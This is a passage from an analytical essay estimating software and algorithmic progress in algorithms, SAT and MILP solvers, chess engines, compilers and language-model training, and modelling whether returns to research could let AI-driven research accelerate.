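Sherry and Thompson calculated yearly improvement rates for 110 families in this way and compared them with the growth in processors' scores on SPECInt, a standard speed benchmark, from 1978 to 2017.

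| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Some may already have had the best possible method, some may have attracted little research, and others remain too hard to solve at these sizes. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a method whose number of steps grew as a power of n replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially. With rates this varied, an average is not very informative, and a handful of case studies could produce almost any estimate.

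Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some methods had reached their theoretical limit, that the easy discoveries were gone, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

Each family counts equally in these figures, however widely it is used. Textbook authors may also prefer problems with instructive solutions, so some selection bias probably remains.

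### What worst-case complexity misses

A reduction in complexity can be useless in practice if the new method has a large constant factor. A method that takes 1,000,000n steps has lower complexity than one that takes n², but it is slower for any input smaller than a million. The Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990, is an extreme case. Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of it or its successors.

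To see how common this is, they counted the steps, including constants, in the first and last methods of 65% of the families, mostly from descriptions in the original papers. The improvements were nearly the same as before, so large constants seem to be the exception. They acknowledge that the remaining 35% may be worse, because complicated methods tend to have larger constants and are harder to count. Step counts also don't translate directly into running time, because a step that has to fetch data from main memory takes much longer than one that finds it in the processor's cache.

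The measure can also miss progress entirely. Modern SAT solvers, like older ones, need exponential time on some formulas. Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as zero, reasoning that large problems remain impossible either way. That is reasonable for the worst case, but the formulas people want to solve are usually much easier. Their measure would therefore miss all the progress that Biere and colleagues found in SAT solvers, and most of the progress in MILP.

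The survey also excludes approximate methods, methods that split the same work across several processors, and savings in memory. Sherry and Thompson expect algorithmic progress to have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are large. Their evidence is indirect, since most machine learning problems have no exact answer and so fall outside the survey.

### Factoring on identical processors

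The number field sieve is the standard method for factoring very large numbers. To factor a number N, it looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 91, the squares of 10 and 3 both leave a remainder of 9. Therefore (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) is a multiple of 91, and in this case the two terms are its factors, 7 and 13. For a large N, the program builds such a pair from billions of "relations", which involve numbers with only small prime factors. Collecting relations takes most of the computation. The program then combines them by solving a huge system of linear equations.

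Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, give the approximate growth in the work required as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This formula allows a rough estimate of software progress from Grace's data. The record grew by 5.5 digits a year, from about 112 digits to 222 in two decades. By the formula, that made the task about 900,000 times harder, but the computation used grew only about 10,000-fold. That leaves a factor of 90, or 25% a year, for software. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude. Boudot and colleagues warn that the formula omits a correction large enough to hide considerable speed-ups, and the estimate assumes that the formula also held for the records of around 1990.

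Records are a poor guide to difficulty because they depend on when somebody is willing to fund the computation. Researchers factored a 768-bit number in 2009, but solved a discrete logarithm of the same size only in 2016. Solving a discrete logarithm means finding the exponent x for which gˣ leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime p. Like factoring, this problem underlies common forms of encryption. The delay contributed to a belief that discrete logarithms were much harder than factoring. Boudot and colleagues solved both problems at 795 bits with the same software on the same generation of hardware. Factoring took 953 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) and the discrete logarithm took 3,177, only 3.3 times as many.

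Boudot and colleagues thought a comparison with the factoring record of 2009 would have "very limited meaning", and instead compared their 795-bit discrete logarithm with the one from 2016. The earlier team had spent about 4,000 core-years collecting relations. Boudot and colleagues had identical processors, and by running their own program on them they found that the same stage of the 795-bit problem would take about 3,100 core-years. By the formula, the new problem was 2.25 times harder, so the improvement was 2.25 × 4,000 / 3,100, or about 2.9-fold, in roughly three years.

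That is about 43% a year, but it comes from a single pair of computations and covers only one stage. The new software ran on the old team's processors, so none of the gain came from faster chips. Boudot and colleagues attribute it to carefully chosen settings and to techniques specialists had long known. They chose the settings with a simulator that predicted from a small sample how much computing the whole job would take. None of this changed the method's complexity, so Sherry and Thompson's approach would again show no progress.

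### Compilers and Proebsting's law

An optimising compiler translates the code that people write into processor instructions and tries to make them run fast. Progress in compiler optimisation has been slow. Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* recounts that Todd Proebsting observed in 1998 that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. That is 4% a year, whereas the capacity of chips, doubling every 18 to 24 months under Moore's law, grew by 41 to 59% a year. A later article with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), quotes a passage in which Proebsting wondered whether researchers should work on programmers' productivity instead of compiler optimisation.

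*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) argues that the law's 4% probably overstates the gains, and explains why the law is hard to check. A proper test would compile the same programs with an old and a new compiler for the same machine. This is easy over a few years, but over decades it requires a machine and a set of programs that both compilers support. Measuring how the speed gap between optimised and unoptimised code changes over time doesn't solve the problem, because the quality of the unoptimised code can change too.

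*Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) includes a short-range test of this kind, which compared six versions of the widely used compiler gcc, from 5 to 14, on one automatically generated program. The newer versions produced faster code at the higher optimisation settings. But compiling took about 42% longer after nine years, and 31% longer even with optimisation switched off. Slower compiling is often worthwhile if the code runs faster, because a developer compiles a program once and users run it many times. One artificial program is too little evidence to confirm or refute a rate of 4%.

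Compilers have improved slowly despite a lot of work on them. By 2012, gcc had over 160 options for optimisations that don't depend on the type of processor, according to The Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012). A likely reason for the slow progress is that a compiler has to preserve the method the programmer chose. It can make each step of an n³ method faster, but it generally can't replace the method with a linear one.

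A processor's score on the SPEC benchmarks depends on the compiler that built the test programs, as ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* points out for the 2026 edition. The hardware baseline that Sherry and Thompson used therefore probably includes some compiler progress. Because compilers improve by 4% a year or less, this only slightly understates how fast algorithms improved relative to hardware.

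### How much came from computing power

Thompson and colleagues approached the question from the hardware side. They regressed performance on computing power in four fields besides chess.

| Field | Gain associated with ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
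| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

They conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in these fields and warn that progress will slow as faster computing becomes harder to obtain.

The objection to the chess regression applies to the others too, since they attribute gains from software to compute when both improved at the same time. Suppose computing power grows tenfold every five years, adding 100 points to a program's rating, and better software steadily adds another 100 in the same time. A regression on compute alone would give 200 points per tenfold increase and explain all of the variation, although software produced half the gain. The unexplained variation doesn't measure software progress either. In Go, it is 51% of the total and includes errors in converting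 players' ranks to Elo and differences between good and bad programs of the same period.

Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading of their regressions with other evidence. The US weather agency tests whether a forecast that normally has to finish in one hour would improve if it ran for two, and uses the results to justify buying faster computers. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines. This is good evidence that more compute helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the past improvement would have happened with compute alone. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

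In weather forecasting, those changes are hard to separate from the hardware. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into cells, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much computation. The leading European model went from cells 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule takes about 13,000 times as much computation. A model written for 9-kilometre cells would have been useless on a 1979 computer. Forecasters also benefited from satellites and other new instruments, and the regression attributes any steady gain from those to compute too. A cleaner test would be to run an old forecasting model and a new one on the same new computer with the same observations.

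The data for the last two fields are thin. Of about 200 papers from protein-folding competitions, only five allowed an estimate of the computing power used. Two of the five describe successive versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program, which differ in design as well as in compute. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but found usable data only for BP. They removed the long-term trend from BP's drilling results because good sites become harder to find over time. This also removed the effect of any steady improvement in software, so the 85% applies only to the remaining variation.

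## The research effort and test computation behind the gains

To estimate what abundant research labour could do, we have to relate past speed-ups to the research effort behind them. Image-recognition software, for example, has improved faster than SAT solvers, but the number of people working on it also grew much faster.

### A model of research

Economists often use a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity growth. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much a program achieves with a given amount of computation, and let L be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

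growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β).

The constant a sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

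The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. When λ is 1 and a field is well past its beginnings, S grows as the r-th power of cumulative research input, so each doubling of that input produces r doublings of S. If such a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far, the next r doublings of S will take another 1,000.

| Cumulative researcher-years | S if r = 0.8 | S if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
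| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 1,000 |

With a constant staff of 100, the first tenfold rise takes 90 years and the second takes 900, so progress slows in both columns unless the staff grows. If λ is not 1, r has a slightly different meaning. S would now be 10^r times as high if the field had employed ten times as many researchers in every year of its history.

### Why the threshold is 1

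Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. The equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β).

Each doubling of S multiplies the pace by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1.

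For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. The fifth takes about five months, and the first ten take 4.4 years altogether. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so the fifth takes two years and the first ten take almost 25 years.

Taken literally, the case with r = 1.5 leads to infinitely many doublings within five years. Chan and colleagues point out that physical limits make this impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1. The model assumes that research needs only labour. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that if research also needs experiments, and better software doesn't let them run on much less computation, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

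### An estimate from Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described their study as the most detailed to date on returns to software research, but called the evidence inconclusive.

Their best data come from Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They measured output using 255 measurements of the engine's strength, converted from Elo into efficiency at a constant rate of about 99 points per doubling. They measured input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. They fitted a version of the model with random variation, including sudden jumps, because the neural network had made efficiency jump in 2020.

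The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests makes progress 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28%. The estimate of r is a little below the threshold of 1, but a value slightly above 1 would also fit the data.

A simpler method, which assumes that S and L both grow at steady rates, gives a very different estimate of r. Under that assumption, L^λ × S^(−β) must stay constant, so r equals the growth rate of S divided by that of L. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so r would be 2.4. This estimate is misleading because Stockfish's progress was not in a steady state. With the fitted values, tests growing by 23% a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%.

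The evidence that testing mattered at all is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but not strong. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest, it did only slightly better than a version in which progress didn't depend on the number of tests. Progress may also have led to more testing, since volunteers might lend more machines when development is going well. For the US economy as a whole, their method gives an r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that research input had no effect there.

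The estimate of r is also inversely proportional to the number of Elo points gained per doubling of computation. At 70 points, hippke's figure for the range in which engines usually play, r would be 1.17. But the Stockfish project's own ratings exaggerate gains. The project rated versions 3 and 13 as 631 points apart, while hippke found that five doublings of computation closed the gap. By that measure, a doubling is worth 126 points, which would make r 0.65. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty.

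Using a single exchange rate for all eleven years probably biases r downwards, since a doubling adds fewer points to a strong engine than to a weak one. At that rate, version 17's lead of 164 points over version 14 converts to an efficiency gain of about three times, but in one-minute games version 14 needed about 16 times as much time to match version 17. The single rate therefore makes recent progress look slower than it was, which raises the estimate of β.

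### SAT, linear programming and machine learning

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues' only measure of output was an average rate of improvement. They measured input by counting the people who had published papers in the field. They began with a wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it using these data.

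| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Growth in authors per year | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 89% | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 58% | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 9% | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(The growth in authors is worked out from their doubling times and their simple estimates of r.)

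Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving but has a much lower r, because its number of authors grew about ten times as fast. All four medians are above 1, but Epoch AI gives more weight to chess, where the data are best, and describes none of the results as significantly above 1. The SAT interval lies entirely above 1, but it rests on the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers rather than measuring it. They combined the claim in the Time Leap Challenge that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. If they had used Grace's 13% yearly reduction in solving time instead, the simple method would give an r of about 1.7 rather than 4.2.

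The estimate of r for linear programming depends on the period chosen. It uses the ninefold gain over two decades reported by Koch and colleagues, or about 12% a year. Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004 show 66% a year, which would give a much higher r unless the number of authors also grew several times as fast in that period.

The choice of which authors to count matters just as much. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted people whose papers concerned both vision and deep learning, a speciality that grew from almost nothing. If they had counted a broader group that grew by 30% a year, the simple method would give 3.5 instead of 1.45. They acknowledge having no principled way to choose, because one data point per field is too little to test which measure fits best.

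These data also can't separate λ from β. The 90% interval for λ in SAT runs from 0.39 to 11.3. If AI suddenly multiplied the research workforce by 1,000, progress would at first be 1,000 times faster with λ = 1, but only 15 times faster with the chess estimate of 0.39.

The two machine-learning estimates don't quite fit the feedback loop either, because they measure how much computation or practice a system needs for training. A program that takes half as much computation to train doesn't necessarily take less to run, so the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run might not change.

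### Estimates from AI companies

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) repeated the calculation for vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. It used the number of papers as the input. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

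A count of papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of the network and owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input, as they estimate from its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. But this measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on and which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

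*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also weights people and compute by their shares of spending, and it collects estimates of how fast each has grown. With staff growing 2.5-fold a year, chips growing 3.3-fold and a third of spending going to staff, research input triples every year. The value of r then depends on which estimate of software progress one accepts.

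| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

Every value in this table assumes that labour and compute grow together. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if a 1% rise in labour always raises research input by a third of a percent, all their estimates fall by two thirds, to below 1. It is unsettled how far labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

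### What it takes to improve Stockfish

Stockfish runs on a laptop, but developing it takes far more computing power. Its developers test a proposed change by having the changed version play the current one. Most successful changes add only a little strength, so detecting the improvement takes many games.

One Elo point raises the expected score per game by about 0.00144. If 60% of games are draws, the result of a single game typically deviates from the average by about 0.316. Averaging over n games divides this noise by √n, so a one-point gain is twice as large as the noise after (2 × 0.316 / 0.00144)² games, or about 190,000. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games.

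Testing a change over 190,000 games takes one processor core about 44 days if each side has ten seconds per game. A programmer with an eight-core computer could test about 65 such changes a year. Fishtest distributes the games among volunteers' machines, and the Stockfish project put Fishtest's capacity at tens of thousands of cores when version 16 came out in 2023. Even 10,000 cores could test more than 200 such changes a day. The project still asks Stockfish users to lend it hours or days of processor time.

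According to Erdil and colleagues' figures, the number of tests per day rose about tenfold in eleven years, or 23% a year. The computation used for testing may have grown faster. If the typical change became smaller over the years, each test needed more games. The volunteers' processors also became faster. If the input grew by 40% a year, for example, the simple estimate of r would fall from 2.4 to 1.4.

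We can therefore learn little about labour alone from the chess estimate. Programmers write the changes, but each test also uses a lot of machine time. If the number of test machines had stayed fixed, additional programmers would have proposed more changes, but many would have had to wait to be tested. The programmers could still have helped by choosing better candidates to test, or by finding larger improvements, which take fewer games to detect. A gain of 93 points, which the neural network brought in its first large test, shows up within a few dozen games.

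Preparing the network's training data also required computation. The data for Stockfish 19 contained hundreds of billions of positions, and the developers had a strong Leela network rescore all of them. Leela's network is large and slow, so it scores the positions in advance, and Stockfish's small network learns to predict those scores. If one graphics processor could score 10,000 positions a second, it would take 231 days to score 200 billion. That excludes the computation used to train Leela.

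Go is an even clearer case. In the discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a commenter described how the Go program KataGo reaches a rating of about 2,300 on an online server while running on a single processor core, with almost no search, by relying on its trained network. Older programs can't reach that rating even on large computing clusters, so this is a very large software gain on fixed hardware. The commenter attributes most of it to new hardware that made training such networks practical, since the underlying algorithms are comparatively old.

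### Test computation in SAT and MILP

SAT and MILP developers also test their programs on large sets of problems. The time limits of the tests in earlier sections give an upper bound on the computing time of a full run.

| Test | Computation |
|---|---|
| One SAT solver on 400 instances, 5,000 seconds each | up to 23 core-days |
| One version of CPLEX on Bixby's 1,892 models, 30,000 seconds each | up to 1.8 machine-years |
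| A one-point change to Stockfish, 190,000 ten-second games | about 44 core-days |
| 10,000 Fishtest cores in constant use for a year | 10,000 core-years |

A full SAT run takes at most about half as much computation as the chess test, while a full MILP run can take far more. The main difference from chess is how many tests developers can run. A SAT team that ran the full set 100 times a year would use at most about six core-years, and a company that repeated Bixby's test every week for a year would use at most about 94 machine-years. Fishtest at full capacity would provide over 100 times that much in a year. SAT solvers therefore seem to be better evidence than Stockfish of what people can achieve with modest test computation, even though their r is much harder to estimate.

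Developers of linear programming solvers also got faster computers. Bixby estimates that these machines became 1,600 times faster between 1988 and 2004, so a set of tests that would have taken a year in 1988 took five and a half hours in 2004. Developers could try many more ideas, and on larger problems.

In all these fields, the comparisons held fixed the hardware used to run the program, but not the hardware researchers used to develop it. The same is true of AI, where experiments take up most of the computing power used for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models and the rest for experiments.

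## Training neural networks with less computation

A neural network gets its abilities from training, in which a program adjusts the network's weights to fit a large number of examples. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The count doesn't depend on the chip's speed, so researchers can compare old and new methods without running them on the same machine. Software progress is the yearly fall in the number of operations needed to train a network to a fixed standard.

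### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which also extended Bixby's MILP data, mainly studied image recognition. They trained later networks from public code and counted the training operations each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown by about 70% a year.

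Newer networks could need less computation by making fewer passes through the training images or by using fewer operations per pass. GoogleNet took 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but used 2.6 times as many operations per pass. EfficientNet took 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and used half as many operations per pass.

The factor of 44 depends on arbitrary details. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the weight adjustments shrink more smoothly during training, which often changed a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

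How important software appears also depends on the choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that software looks unimportant when the target is easy, because old networks can reach it with a little more computation. When the target is hard, software seems responsible for almost all the progress, because old networks might never reach it. Testers of MILP solvers had the same trouble with problems that old versions couldn't solve.

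Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used mostly published results instead of retraining old models. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in three standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

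In the formula, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data and t is time in years. The constants a and b describe how fast better methods make a given model size or amount of data act like a larger one. The version chosen from about 90 candidates predicted held-out results well. It implies that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

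As in the chess and weather regressions, computing power and methods improved together, so the data can't easily separate their effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Versions of the formula in which α and β changed over time fitted nearly as well. In those versions, better methods save more computation in large training runs than in small ones.

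### Recent estimates

Most tests of language models become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 38 tests and 179 models on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve with the model's capability minus the test's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

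To separate software from computation, they used families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Within a family,

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by 0.297 a year and k is 0.168, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. They had enough data for only three families, and these give different answers.

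| Family | k | Capability gained per year at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

The yearly fall in compute could be anywhere from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold once statistical uncertainty is included. Ho and colleagues (2025) were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

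For a frozen stock of chips, the capability gained at fixed compute is a more useful figure than the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability, and it varies much less between families. The central estimate is 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while their training compute was growing. At the central estimate, better methods alone would have produced a little over half of that improvement, provided that researchers could have found them without the growing compute.

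Reaching an old level of capability with less computation, often called catch-up progress, is different from making the best possible model with a given large amount of computation. The sixfold estimate comes from models that were the most capable when they were released. For models of any size that used the best methods of their time, Ho and colleagues (2025) found a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

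The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. For each of several levels, it tracks the models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average that weights the levels subjectively is 60-fold. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

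| Estimate | Period | Standard | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | to 2025 | 38 tests combined | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best methods | to 2025 | 38 tests combined | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
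| MIRI, catch-up | 2023–2025 | An index of tests | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates also include post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as an up to tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But reasoning models also use much more computation for each answer, which none of these estimates includes.

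Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, may also inflate catch-up estimates. The small model's training compute excludes the compute used to train the large one, much as Stockfish's excludes Leela's. Distillation doesn't seem to explain much of the estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* data, where adding distilled models lowered it from 6-fold to 5-fold, but developers often don't disclose using it.

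Gains on tests can exaggerate gains in usefulness. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found the 16- to 26-fold gains for middling capability levels reasonable as a measure of test scores, but thought the analysis overestimated real progress, partly because developers may tune newer models to the tests and test questions leak into training data.

Other sources mostly give lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold based on falling prices. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the gain might come from better training data.

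The best estimate is that training efficiency has improved several-fold each year, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. That is faster than the 54% a year that hippke's matches imply for Stockfish, and far faster than the roughly 20% a year for MILP solvers. But AI research also grew much faster than research in those fields, and so did the computation it used.

### A design whose advantage grows with the budget

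Most of these estimates assume that a year's progress saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the standard pre-2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlap. Including published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test still gives a total of less than 100-fold, whereas the rate in the 2024 study implies about 22,000-fold by 2023.

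Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to one change of design. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one word at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can look back at every earlier word in its input directly. They trained both designs at a range of sizes. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable, and they put this minimum at 1.9. For the loss above the minimum, they found

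LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where C is the training budget in FLOP. An LSTM with a budget of 10^18 has an excess loss of 2.47. Putting 2.47 into the Transformer's formula and solving for C gives about 3.9 × 10^16, so the Transformer does equally well with 26 times less computation. The same calculation works for other budgets, and in the opposite direction.

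| Training budget (FLOP) | LSTM's excess loss | Factor by which a Transformer can cut this budget and still match the LSTM | Factor by which an LSTM must exceed this budget to match a Transformer that uses all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 94 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 340 | 3,200 |

The increase down the table comes entirely from using more training compute, not from new ideas. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate going from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP takes about ten years.

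The larger figures are uncertain. The biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), so the two lower rows are extrapolations. For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from all innovations. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 held fixed, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. Researchers have also put little effort into training large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap.

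Still, direct measurements show the advantage growing from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the tested range. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress improved efficiency only about 20-fold at a fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP, or 35% a year, which is between the rates for MILP and chess. AI's software record therefore looks exceptional mainly when the comparison accounts for today's training budgets.

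Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow software progress. Researchers without large budgets may not notice ideas that help only in large training runs.

### How much computation the experiments took

Barnett provides some evidence against that expectation. He took his 36 innovations from the published designs of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more total operations than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. He concludes that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

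In Gundlach and colleagues' account, the Transformer was the most valuable innovation and one of those that took less computation to develop. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Those for RMSNorm, a small change to how a network rescales its internal values, took more than three times as much computation. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible computation to develop, because they made the same calculation run faster without changing its result. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, was one of these, but its researchers used almost 600 times the hardware capacity of the Transformer team.

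A count of innovations gives each one the same weight, so half of them may represent much more or less than half of the progress. Barnett counts only the research that introduced each idea, and establishing that an idea works in large models may take far more computation. Inventing the Transformer took little computation, but its advantage over the LSTM became so large only as models were trained with more. He also leaves out post-training and the leading companies' unpublished methods. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

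The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median innovation overall will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

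The NanoGPT speedrun is the one record in AI that closely resembles those for chess engines and SAT solvers. Contestants use one machine with eight H100s to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. The list of record times, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, begins with 45 minutes in May 2024.

| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
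|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 |
| January 2025 | 3 min | 15 |
| Later in 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 31 |
| June 2026 | 77.3 s | 35 |

The average gain is nearly sixfold a year, but progress slowed sharply. Contestants made training 15 times faster in the first eight months and only another 2.3 times faster in the next 17, a rate of about 80% a year.

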